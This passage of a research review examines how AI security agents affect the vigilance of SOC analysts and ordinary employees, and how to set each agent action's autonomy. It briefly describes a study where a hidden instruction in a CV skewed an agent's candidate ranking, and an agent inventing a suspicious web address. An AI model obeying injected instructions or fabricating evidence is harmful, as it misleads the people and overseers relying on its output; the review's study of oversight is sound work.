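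The order of the emails may also have mattered. Cleared emails came in positions 6 to 25, when analysts may have been tired or decided that they had already seen the dangerous ones. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report them in a form that allows this.

The asymmetry may also be smaller than it looks. Each analyst had only one wrongly flagged email, so the 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference is very roughly −13 to +25 points. Bono's claim that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping" malicious verdicts may be right, but the trial was too small to establish it.

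### Whether those analysts were complacent

By the trial's scoring, the aware analysts should have checked less. Someone who copied every verdict without opening an email would have scored 35 points out of 40 and finished much faster. Based on the averages in the table, the aware group scored about 33 and the control group about 29.

The result depends on treating a missed attack as only four times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed attack were 100 times as bad, the aware group would have narrowly beaten someone who copied the agent. The four-to-one ratio comes from the experiment's payment scheme, which isn't evidence of the right ratio for a company.

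Both groups found about four of the five attacks in each queue, but the aware group raised about three false alarms and the control group about seven. The agent therefore helped on balance, even with its seeded errors, but it changed which attacks got through. The control group missed phishing emails at about the same rate whether the agent had flagged them (18%) or cleared them (17%), while the aware group missed 12% of the flagged ones and 46% of the cleared ones. The aware group thus did worse on the attacks the agent missed, which is where a human reviewer is most useful. An attacker who learned to fool the agent would also face a less suspicious human reviewer.

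The effect may differ in size in practice. Bono constructed the false negatives from phishing emails that the agent had in fact recognised. Emails that fool a real agent are probably harder to spot, and analysts working alone might miss many of them too. The gap between the groups could then be smaller, though more attacks would get through in both. Bono concludes that analysts should not re-read cleared emails at all.

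### When the AI makes no mistakes

Most other studies of AI in SOCs include no seeded errors. The best known is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark the non-profit released with Dropzone AI, the vendor of the tested agent. The Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the main figures. The 148 participants investigated two alerts, one about a publicly accessible storage folder on Amazon's cloud and one about failed logins to a Microsoft account system. Some used Dropzone's agent and others worked manually.

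Participants with the agent finished the two investigations 45% and 61% faster. They reached the right conclusion 97% of the time on the storage alert, compared with 68% for manual work, and 85% of the time on the login alert, compared with 63%.

These gains are impressive, but they don't show whether analysts checked the agent's work. When the agent is right, an analyst who copies its answer scores the same as one who verifies it carefully. The benchmark also covered only escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It leaves out cases that the agent has cleared, and in Microsoft's trial the large rise in errors came on emails of that kind.

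The Cloud Security Alliance also argues that AI protects analysts from fatigue. It scored the completeness of each investigation against seven expected steps. Between the first alert and the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the group with the agent. But two alerts are a very short test of fatigue, and they were different kinds of alert, so the second may simply have led to shorter answers. Accuracy fell more with the agent, by 12 points compared with 5 points without it. A complete report is also weak evidence of attention if the analyst can take the steps from the agent's summary.

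### Advisers that are often wrong

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that made many mistakes. None of the 58 participants was a professional analyst. In one task, 34 people judged emails with help from Llama 2. In the other, 24 people with a background in computer science judged records of network traffic with help from GPT-4. Both models acted as assistants, answering whatever the participants asked, and both are now several generations old.

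On the network task, people working with GPT-4 found 75% of the intrusions, more than people alone (59%) or GPT-4 alone (50%). If participants had just deferred to the model, they would have found about 50%. Some of the gain could be from practice, though, since everyone did the unaided half first, and each person judged only four records in total. The gain on emails was much smaller, with the share of phishing found rising from 91% to 94%.

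Tariq and colleagues also counted 28 cases in which participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice, 14 in which they ignored good advice and stayed wrong, and 8 in which they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Under-reliance looks like the bigger problem here, but bad advice was rare, so participants had few chances to over-rely on it. GPT-4 was wrong in about six of the 48 network sessions (13%). Five of the eight harmful changes came from that task, so if the two counts refer to the same sessions, participants switched to a wrong answer in nearly every session where GPT-4 was wrong.

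In the email task, the odds that people followed the model's advice were nearly five times higher when it stated its verdict confidently. If a security agent writes every summary in the same assured tone, the analyst can't tell from the wording which verdicts are doubtful. An agent that varies its tone needs to sound more confident only when its verdict is more likely to be correct.

### Fewer clicks with a better detector

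An older experiment, *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security* (Cain, 2016), measured checking directly. It gave 101 first-year psychology students a list of network events and a printed list of alerts from an intrusion detector, software that flags suspicious activity. The detector was 97.25% reliable for one group and 60% reliable for the other, and the students knew their detector's reliability. They could click on any event to see more detail before deciding whether it was an attack.

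Cain subtracted each student's clicks from 1,000 to get a complacency score. Reversing that calculation gives an average of about 188 clicks with the reliable detector and 397 with the unreliable one. So people check less when the automation is better, in this case about half as much.

Halving the number of clicks may not be complacency in the sense used here. The unreliable detector missed 40% of attacks and the reliable one 2.75%, about a fifteenth as many, so the reduction in clicks looks rather cautious by comparison. The students with the reliable detector were not significantly better or worse at detecting attacks than the others. Both groups did worse than their detector would have done alone, which is unsurprising for beginners.

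Students with the reliable detector reported less trust, averaging 14.3 on the questionnaire compared with 18.8. Cain had expected them to report more, and had expected that trust to explain why they checked less. Cain suggests that they spent too little time on the task for trust to form, or that they didn't see the detector as separate from the list of events. Either way, these students' answers about trust would have been a poor guide to how much they checked. A SOC manager who surveys analysts about their trust in an agent could likewise misjudge how much they check its work.

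### An agent at a NATO exercise

At NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in 2022, six teams had to run the computers and power grid of a fictitious military base while attacking one another. Blakely, Billings and colleagues gave three randomly chosen teams a prototype of the kind of agent that Kott had proposed (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, 2023). The teams worked remotely from separate countries and did not know the scenario or the networks in advance, according to SoS-VO's *International Experts Put Argonne's Cybersecurity Defense Software Through the Wringer*.

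This is closer to real defence than a queue of 25 emails, but six teams are too few for a firm result. Even if the agent had no effect, the three teams using it would take the top three places one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six. The teams' results also depended on one another, because each team's attacks lowered another's score. Blakely and colleagues used system uptime and the teams' own reports to judge how well the agent helped. Neither measures how closely the operators watched the agent, and a team could keep its power on all day without checking it.

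### What analysts do in working SOCs

Field studies avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but in real work nobody knows for certain which alerts were attacks. These studies can therefore record what analysts do with AI, but they provide much less evidence about whether the analysts were right to do it.

Before agents became common, analysts mainly used language models for small pieces of work. Ndichu and colleagues describe a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months, or only about seven per analyst per month. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. One-off conversations made up 41% of the analysts' interactions. Analysts who use AI this way still investigate alerts themselves, so there is little for them to become complacent about.

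*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) found that even getting analysts to use AI tools takes work. Two doctoral researchers joined a multinational company's security operations centre for six months and built tools with its staff, including one that wrote database queries and one that drafted reports on the causes of incidents. The query tool was unpopular at first because it produced generic or invented values. Use increased after the researchers let analysts paste in their own logs and added examples from the analysts' daily work. The analysts' early reluctance suggests that over-reliance is not automatic. However, the study followed adoption and trust, and did not measure whether analysts kept checking the tool's output once they liked using it.

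The closest look at analysts reviewing an agent is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC staffed mostly by students. Two researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent. For each alert, the agent chose which records to look up and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It had read-only access, so it could not close an alert or change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts in the last few months of the fieldwork, and the researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

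Analysts left most of the agent's text unchanged. Half of the final reports matched the agent's draft by 96.7% or more on a measure of shared wording, and analysts wrote only 10 of the 108 reports from scratch. On 91 alerts, the analyst sent the agent no more messages after starting the investigation. Analysts changed the agent's judgements more often than its wording. They kept its verdict on 72 alerts, or 67%, and deleted its recommended action on 34 alerts.

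Banstola and colleagues say these changes seem to ease the concern about over-trust. They also describe an analyst who caught the agent inventing a suspicious web address by asking where the address came from, so these analysts were not approving everything unread.

Analysts changed the agent's verdict on 36 alerts, and in 34 of those they made it less alarming. They often had a good reason. In 15 cases, the agent gave an uncertain verdict on a connection through a tunnelling service, and the analysts knew that students on a university network routinely set these up. But the analysts also agreed with the agent on all 38 alerts it rated harmless.

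That resembles the Microsoft result, where people were much readier to accept a clearance. It could equally be good judgement, because nearly all alerts in most SOCs are harmless and all 38 verdicts may well have been correct. Banstola and colleagues did not have anyone independently re-investigate the alerts, so their data cannot show how often analysts catch attacks that the agent missed. The data do show that analysts can review dozens of an agent's clearances without overturning any, and that a manager could not tell from the reviews alone whether that was a good sign.

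The analysts' willingness to use the agent depended heavily on how it presented its evidence. They submitted only three alerts to it in the first four weeks. Then the researchers added screenshots of the pages that the agent had consulted, and over the final four weeks analysts used it for 48% of the SOC's alerts. A screenshot helps against invented evidence by showing that a lookup happened, but the agent may still have drawn the wrong conclusion, and analysts can paste the screenshot into a report without thinking. Towards the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the agent's name. The analysts knew that the agent was experimental and unofficial, and Banstola and colleagues expect that this made them more careful than they would be with an approved product.

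### What practitioners worry about

Security staff have begun to worry about over-reliance on AI. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers, security chiefs and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. All 25 had used language models.

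Earlier studies of SOCs mostly recorded complaints about false alarms. These interviewees were more afraid that a model would label an attack harmless and an analyst would accept the label. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks, which included invented facts and leaks of confidential data. The interviewers had supplied the list and defined over-reliance as a threat to human oversight, which may have raised its rating, but participants had also voiced concerns before they saw the list.

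The interviewees blamed over-reliance mainly on people, citing inexperience, habit, tiredness, time pressure, convincing explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. One manager predicted that analysts would gradually "skip the review, because it's easier" more and more often, until the model was making decisions that nobody had noticed handing over. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

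These are informed opinions, and the experiments support some more than others. Microsoft's trial supports the fear of missed attacks. The role of time pressure is less clear, since the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did not abandon correct judgements more often when they had to hurry. Interview admissions probably understate the problem, because most people are reluctant to tell a researcher that they skip checks.

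Most interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The Microsoft figures partly support this, since analysts stayed about as good at recognising attacks when the agent had flagged them. But each extra false alarm adds to the queue that the agent was supposed to shorten, and if "malicious" verdicts are usually wrong, analysts may start to ignore those too.

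### How much autonomy the systems had

Almost all of this evidence concerns AI that advises people or investigates for them. The table separates what each system did from what the researchers recorded.

| Study | What the AI did | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bono | Judged emails; analysts still decided on all 25 | Decisions and times, with seeded errors |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Investigated alerts; people drew the conclusions | Accuracy, speed and completeness |
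| Tariq and colleagues | Answered questions | Decisions before and after advice |
| Cain | Listed suspected attacks | Clicks, detection and reported trust |
| Blakely and colleagues | Supported teams under attack | Uptime and teams' own reports |
| Banstola and colleagues | Investigated with read-only access and drafted reports | Drafts, final reports and interviews |
| Hahn and colleagues | Wrote queries and drafted reports | Field notes on use and feedback |
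| Thurner and colleagues | Various uses, mostly as an assistant | Opinions and reported experience |

None of these studies varied the agent's autonomy. Microsoft's agent normally closes harmless emails without asking, but Bono switched that off so that the analysts would judge every email. The aware and blind groups differed in whether they saw the agent's verdicts, not in how much authority it had. Half of the NATO teams had an agent and half did not, which compares some automation with none. In the university SOC, the agent had the same read-only access throughout.

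The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company uses a language model to help automate its response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Nobody has published measurements of how closely the company's analysts watch the result.

There is no direct evidence from a security operations centre on whether analysts pay less attention when an agent asks for approval than when it only makes a recommendation, and even less when it acts first and reports afterwards. General research on automation predicts that their attention would fall at each step. To test it, researchers could give analysts the same agent with the same seeded errors and vary only what it may do before a person approves. The experiment would have to run for weeks, with errors nearly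 as rare as in real work.

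## What happens to employees and other ordinary users

Checking an agent's work is part of an analyst's job, but employees like Dana don't have to do it, and many know only vaguely that something protects them. There are good reasons to expect protection to make people less careful, but the evidence is thin and mostly concerns other kinds of software. No published study appears to have measured whether a defensive agent's autonomy affects how alert ordinary users are.

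### How protection could make people careless

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has made an activity safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) applies John Adams's idea of a "risk thermostat" to computer security. People weigh their appetite for risk, which depends on the rewards, against the danger they perceive, which depends on the accidents they have had. Dana's reward for opening an attachment at once is finishing the payroll sooner. If an agent quietly prevents the accidents, the danger will seem smaller to her even if she has never heard of it.

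*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, which found risk compensation in some settings but not in others. The effect depended on how visible the safety measure was, how much effect people thought it had, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they had over the situation. An agent that works silently on a server is much less visible than one that messages employees about their logins, so risk compensation should be stronger with the second. But nearly all the research is about injuries and health, and it doesn't estimate how much of a security agent's benefit careless behaviour would cancel.

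Employees may also believe a danger is real but think that dealing with it is the security team's job. *ConGISATA* (2026), which presents a game-based system of security training, draws on research into passive risk, the risk a person takes by failing to act, such as waiting until morning to look for a missing laptop. People judge a passive risk to be smaller than an equivalent active one, and feeling less responsible may make them less inclined to do anything about it. In three studies that *ConGISATA* describes, people with a stronger tendency to take passive risks also behaved less safely with computers. Those studies compared personalities, so they don't show that having a security team makes anyone more passive.

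People may also take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, and often they are right. Suppose 1% of Dana's messages are malicious, and the agent flags 90% of those and hardly any harmless ones. A message without a warning then has only about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. But this reasoning works only for channels the agent monitors. If a caller asks Dana for her password and the agent has no access to her phone, the lack of a warning is no evidence that the caller is honest.

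Finally, people may get worse at recognising attacks because good filters let few through. This would happen more slowly than the other changes and be harder to undo. An employee who hears that the filter has failed can become more careful the same afternoon, but can't learn to recognise a forged invoice that quickly.

### Trust among 380 employees

The most direct evidence about employees comes from a survey reported in *Exploring Contrasting Effects of Trust in Organizational Security Practices and Protective Structures* (Greulich, Lins and colleagues, 2024). The survey used an online panel of people who had worked full time at a midsize or large American company for at least a year and sometimes handled sensitive data. Of 744 people who received the survey, 607 completed it, and the researchers kept 380 after removing those who were ineligible or answered carelessly.

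The survey measured two kinds of trust. Trust in protective structures is the belief that the organisation has safeguards, such as security software and policies, that make its computers safe to use. Trust in security practices is the belief that the organisation treats employees fairly when it makes security demands of them. Participants also answered questions about complacency (relaxing because they felt satisfied with the organisation's protection), how alert they were to security, and what precautions they took.

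Greulich and colleagues then estimated how each kind of trust related to complacency with the other held constant. The table compares these estimates with the simple correlations.

| Kind of trust | Simple correlation with complacency | Estimate with the other kind of trust held constant |
|---|---|---|
| In protective structures | 0.144 | 0.318 |
| In security practices | −0.006 | −0.309 |

The estimate of 0.318 means that if two employees trust the organisation's practices equally but one trusts the safeguards one standard deviation more, that employee should be about a third of a standard deviation more complacent. The warning that trust in safeguards can make employees complacent is based on this result.

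However, employees who trust the company's technology usually trust the company too (the correlation is 0.73). An employee who scores one standard deviation higher than a colleague on both kinds of trust should be almost exactly as complacent as that colleague, because the two effects (0.318 and −0.309) nearly cancel out. The warning therefore applies mainly to people who trust the technology much more than they trust the company.

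The link between complacency and behaviour is weaker still. Complacency had no significant direct effect on precautions, but it had a small indirect effect because complacent employees were less alert and less alert employees took fewer precautions. Each extra point of complacency was associated with roughly a twentieth of a point less precaution-taking on a seven-point scale. Employees who trusted the safeguards more reported taking more precautions overall rather than fewer, with a correlation of 0.32, perhaps because companies with good safeguards also encourage good habits.

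A survey like this can't establish what causes what. Trust may make people complacent, or people who don't want to bother with security may tell themselves that the safeguards are good. Greulich and colleagues tried a model in which alertness influenced complacency, instead of the other way round, and found that it fitted less well. But they collected all the answers at once, so they could not observe which change came first. The precautions were also self-reported. Nobody measured how good each company's safeguards were, so some of the employees who felt well protected may have been right. The researchers recommend experiments and objective records of behaviour as the next step.

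### When phishing becomes rare

Experiments on whether antivirus software makes people careless are hard to find, even though people have relied on it for decades. Greulich and colleagues mention it only as an example of a safeguard. Researchers have paid more attention to what happens when attacks become rare, as they do behind a good email filter.

In one experiment, Sawyer and Hancock varied the share of emails that contained an attack, setting it at 1%, 5% or 20% for different participants. According to the security company Kaspersky, people were worse at spotting attacks when attacks were rarer, but the participants were just 33 students. Each student handled 300 emails, so those in the 1% group saw only about three attacks, and a single lucky guess could change a student's detection rate by a third.

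Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the finding with real emails and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails participants saw, depending on their group. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of phishing they missed, in how well they told phishing from ordinary mail, or in how much evidence they wanted before calling an email phishing.

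Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, concluded that rare phishing and a heavy email load can both affect people's judgements. But their participants detected phishing at close to chance levels in every experiment, though they felt confident they were doing well. People who perform at that level have little detection skill to lose when a filter handles phishing for them. Sarno (2020), in *Does One Bad Phish Spoil the Whole Email Load?*, writes that embedded phishing tips can improve performance.

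People probably miss more phishing when it is rare, because rarity has that effect in many other monitoring tasks, but how much more is unknown. These experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of lost practice, since they compared people who saw different numbers of attacks over a short time. To measure those effects, researchers would need to follow employees for months as their filter improved.

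### Advice that is sometimes wrong

People rely more on more accurate security tools, according to research described in SoS-VO's *Phishing for Billions*. They also trust an accurate tool more if it alerts them regularly, because each correct alert is further evidence that it works, but repeated false alarms make them sceptical. Employees might therefore rely more on a good agent that often contacts them than on an equally good one they never notice.

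Relying more on a security tool can make people safer. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, summarises a 2021 study of tools that detect phishing websites. People whose trust matched the tool's real ability relied on it more, and those who relied on it more were better at avoiding phishing sites. A company that encouraged its employees to distrust a good tool could easily make them less safe.

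In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) asked 489 people to judge emails with and without guidance. The guidance was either generic, specific to the email and accurate, or specific with occasional mistakes of the kind an AI system might make. Specific advice helped more than generic advice, but mistakes in it could make people less accurate. Similarly, Bono found that professional analysts missed many more of the attacks that an agent had wrongly cleared.

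*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) presents an AI system that helps people judge suspicious messages. The system's developers warn that users may accept its score without thinking about the conversation, and they suggest questions that lead users through the conversation step by step. These questions might help when a user is already unsure about a message, but few people would answer them for every text they receive.

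### Two experiments with agents

Two larger experiments involved AI agents, but neither tested a defensive agent.

In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 450 people an agent that wrote chat messages for them in a simulated work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. With no autonomy, the agent needed approval for every message. With intermediate autonomy, it sent most messages itself but asked for approval when a message seemed to contain sensitive information. With full autonomy, it sent everything and the participant could only watch. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use all the personal information participants had supplied, only what they were willing to share, or none.

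Intermediate autonomy lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49 points on seven-point scales, compared with no autonomy. Full autonomy did not significantly change either. People seem to have liked an agent that acted on its own but asked them about difficult cases, which made them feel more in control.

Those figures apply only to the agent that used personal information freely. For the agent with no personal information, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that intermediate autonomy raised privacy concern by about a point (−0.79 + 1.82) and hardly changed trust. Perhaps the requests for approval made people worry about a leak that could not happen. The researchers also replaced 11 participants whose agent had missed sensitive information and never given a correct reminder, so the results leave out some of the people for whom the safeguard failed most clearly.

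If the result carried over to security, employees might trust an agent that asked them about an occasional login more than one that asked about all logins or none. That trust would not necessarily make them careless, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether participants watched the agent less closely. The harm at stake in their study was an embarrassing message, and the user can usually see what went wrong in such a case.

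In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. The 303 participants each did three everyday or professional tasks with an agent's help. In one task, they chose the best candidate for a job, and a hidden instruction in a CV distorted the agent's ranking. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

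Of the people who received only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something. The figure was 20% when a reminder accompanied every answer, 25% when an alert interrupted suspicious output, and 14.1% overall. These figures overstate detection because they include people who answered "Unsure". Li and colleagues report that 2.7% correctly identified an attack.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also says that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, which is twice the overall rate, possibly because one figure counts people and the other counts tasks. Every task contained an attack, so the study did not measure how many participants would have called an honest agent's work questionable. The finding that most people noticed nothing seems safe, but the 8.6%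 figure is only a rough measure of human attention.

As a side effect of the warnings, participants who missed an attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had seen the stronger warnings. One said that the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". A company that tells employees about its new security agent could unintentionally raise their trust in the same way, if they remember that the agent protects them but forget what it can't do.

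Participants in Li and colleagues' study were using the agent to finish a task that absorbed much of their attention. Dana doesn't use her company's security agent that way, and may see only an occasional message from it. She might find it easier to doubt the agent because she has less invested in its answer, or harder because she sees so little of its work.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) comes closest to testing a defensive agent with ordinary users. Participants tried an agent that looks for scams in conversations, using examples of scams and harmless chats, and were asked about their trust and confidence before and after. The paper also asked how people respond when the agent is wrong. It describes the results as exploratory feedback because there was no controlled comparison, and it did not set out to test the effect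 of autonomy.

### The "AI Guard-Down Effect"

*The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) proposes a theory, the "AI Guard-Down Effect", of how agents could make users less vigilant. In this theory, people let an agent interpret a message or situation for them. They treat its interpretation as an authoritative sign of safety, so they think less for themselves. The agent's judgement then replaces their own checks ("verification displacement"), and they come to see less threat around them.

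The paper presents the theory and a plan for experiments on sorting messages, sharing sensitive data and using AI tools that an employer has not approved, but it has no results. Abouzahra also proposes adding "strategic friction", deliberately making some actions less smooth so that people stop and think. That may be a good idea, but the theory needs evidence before it can justify the extra effort.

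The risk to users depends largely on whether they become less careful only about what the agent checks, or about other things too. If Dana only reads emails less carefully after the agent has checked them, she may be making sensible use of a good tool. If she also becomes less suspicious of phone calls, which the agent doesn't monitor, the agent has made her easier to defraud. To distinguish these cases, an experiment would need to test how people respond to an attack outside the agent's view, as well as to messages the agent has cleared. It would also need to compare people whose agent only advises them with people whose agent acts by itself.

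### The case for letting employees pay less attention

Watching for attacks takes time that employees need for other work. If a company's 1,000 employees each receive 40 emails a day and spend an extra five seconds checking each one for signs of phishing, the checks take about 56 hours a day, the working time of seven people. If an agent stops nearly all the phishing, employees spend most of that time inspecting harmless mail.

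People are not especially good at this inspection either. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) reports a test in which 30 people each sorted 146 emails. They judged 25.3% of the phishing emails to be legitimate and 11.2% of the legitimate emails to be phishing, even though their only task was to look for phishing. Their overall accuracy implies that nearly half of the emails were phishing, so they had far more reason to be suspicious than someone with a normal inbox. If the company's employees wrongly reported legitimate emails at even a tenth of the 11.2% rate, the SOC would receive about 450 false reports a day.

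It is also hard to make people more vigilant. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomised trial with 19,500 employees of the university's health system. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that the training lowered the failure rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. Between 37% and 51% of the training sessions lasted zero seconds. The failure rate depended far more on the email, ranging from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy.

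A company can also get useful warnings without everyone's attention. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, tested simulated phishing on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 16.81% reported it and 7.22% clicked. If each recipient independently has a 16.81% chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one of n recipients reports it is

1 − (1 − 0.1681)ⁿ

With 10 recipients, that is 84%. If an agent made people half as likely to report, it would fall to 58%. With 50 recipients, it would still be 99% even at the lower rate. So if the same email goes to many people, a company can afford quite a large fall in attention and still hear about the attack. (With 50 recipients there is also a 98% chance that somebody clicks, so the report is more useful for limiting the damage than for preventing it.)

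This makes a strong case for relaxing about mass phishing if an agent stops most of it, but a much weaker case for relaxing about an attack on one person. With a single recipient, a fall in the chance of a report from 17% to 8% loses about half of the warnings, because no colleague has the same email to report. Crowley's survey found that analysts still learn about many incidents from users, and an agent is probably most likely to miss the most carefully targeted attacks.

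### Attacks that still depend on the user

Suppose somebody phones Dana, claims to be the finance director, and asks her to change the bank account for a colleague's salary. She makes the change from her own laptop in Leeds, with her own password, during working hours. The activity looks to the agent like an authorised employee doing her job, so it has nothing to flag unless it also checks bank details or can compare the request with another record. Only Dana heard the call, so catching the fraud depends on whether she thinks it sounded wrong.

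The same is true of a text to her private phone, a visitor who asks her to hold the door, or a thief watching her type in a café. Even an agent that can read the conversation may miss the fraud. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests AI defenders in live conversations with attackers, points out that a detector may react to urgency, odd payment language or bad grammar and fail to identify which relationship the attacker is exploiting. A polite, unhurried request from someone posing as a colleague has few of those signs.

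Requests for passwords need particular care because an attacker can pose as the IT department or its software. Kim, D'Arcy and Straub (2026) suggest in *When Anthropomorphic Realism Backfires* that people have to judge both whether an agent is what it appears to be and whether its request is legitimate, and that settling one question can make them worse at judging the other. They plan an experiment to test whether people give up their credentials but have no results yet. A security agent that messages employees could add to this risk. If employees get used to answering its questions about their logins, an attacker can exploit that habit by imitating the agent.

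In other cases the software passes the decision to the user. *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* describes users as the last line of defence when software can't definitively identify phishing. They may be busy when the warning arrives. Jiang, who studied phishing detection at Binghamton University, says detection can "sometimes plummet under multitasking". He says small reminders can help, and recommends adapting them to the type of attack.

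Companies could therefore ask employees for less attention in general and more at a few specific moments, such as when someone requests a password, a change of bank details or an unusual payment, or when a device goes missing. Dana can call the finance director back on a number she already has without being suspicious all day.

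## Deciding which actions and goals to leave to the agent

A company can't rely on analysts or employees to catch everything its agent gets wrong, so it needs to choose carefully what the agent may do alone. It makes more sense to set autonomy for each action than for the whole agent, because the same agent might rank alerts, delete emails and take servers offline. As a rule, an agent can act alone if people can notice its mistakes without relying on it and can quickly undo them. Riskier actions should wait for approval, and people should always choose the agent's overall aim.

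### Scales of autonomy

Many scales of autonomy build on *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. In their model, each of the four stages of a job, from collecting information to carrying out an action, has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The scale for automating the choice of an action has ten levels. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores people.

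Rating each stage separately shows autonomy that a single overall rating would miss. For example, an agent that must ask before locking Dana's account has still largely made the decision if its summary left out her phone's location.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels of automation used for self-driving cars to security work.

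| Level | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks an address by hand |
| 1 | AI advises | Software ranks alerts and recommends a password reset |
| 2 | AI acts with approval | Software prepares to isolate a critical server and waits for an analyst |
| 3 | AI acts alone on defined tasks | An agent deletes phishing emails and isolates infected computers |
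| 4 | AI runs most operations | An agent hunts for threats, contains ransomware and updates its own detection models |

The examples are more useful than the formula that goes with them:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is the autonomy an agent should have, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is people's trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. If trust is complete, A is 1 however dangerous the action is. With trust at 0.9, both weights at 0.5, moderate complexity (0.4) and the highest possible risk (1), A is still 0.93, which is Level 4. Analysts may well trust an agent most after a long quiet spell, so under this formula the agent could be allowed to take the riskiest actions just when they are checking it least. The formula also leaves out whether anyone can undo the action.

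Mohsin and colleagues define human involvement as 1 − A, where A is the agent's autonomy, so a fully autonomous agent would need none. But at their Level 4, analysts still audit the agent and set its policies. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, list 29 functions in a security operations centre and propose a thirtieth, supervising agents, which includes tuning them and challenging their conclusions. Autonomy may therefore save less human work than the formula implies.

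### Five criteria for each action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a better basis for the choice, with five questions to ask about an action:

- Consequence: how severe is the harm if the action is wrong?
- Reversibility: can people undo the action, and how quickly?
- Time-criticality: does the decision have to come before a competent person could review it?
- Verifiability: can something independent of the agent check whether the action was right?
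- Adversarial exposure: can an attacker influence the information behind the action, or does the action change the agent's own models or detection thresholds?

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor, because a mistake that people can undo takes some time and money to fix but does no lasting damage. Time-criticality depends on the total delay before a review is finished, including time in the queue. A request that an analyst could review in five minutes still waits all night if nobody is on duty until morning.

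Verifiability is easy to overestimate. A company might have a second AI model check the first, but two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = (checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors) ÷ (checker's miss rate on errors from elsewhere)

A ratio of 1 means the agent and the checker fail independently. Suppose the checker misses 10% of errors that people planted but 40% of the agent's own, so ρ is 4. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases, undetected errors occur in 0.4% of cases, instead of the 0.1% a manager would expect from the planted errors. Buying the checker from another company may not solve the problem. Ghanem cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Conventional software with fixed rules is a more independent check, but only for faults its developers anticipated.

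The table simplifies Ghanem's rule for turning the answers into a maximum level of autonomy.

| Most autonomy allowed | When |
|---|---|
| Agent acts alone, and people may never hear about it | The action is easy to undo, low in consequence, easy to verify and hard for attackers to influence |
| Agent acts within limits set in advance; people can stop it and later audit a sample | The action can't wait for review and is easy to undo or verify, or it fails only one of the conditions in the row above |
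| Agent acts after a person approves | The consequence is serious or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for review |
| Agent only advises | The action is hard to verify, and its consequence is serious or attackers can influence it |
| People decide | The change affects the agent's requirements, limits or models, or switches off a security control |

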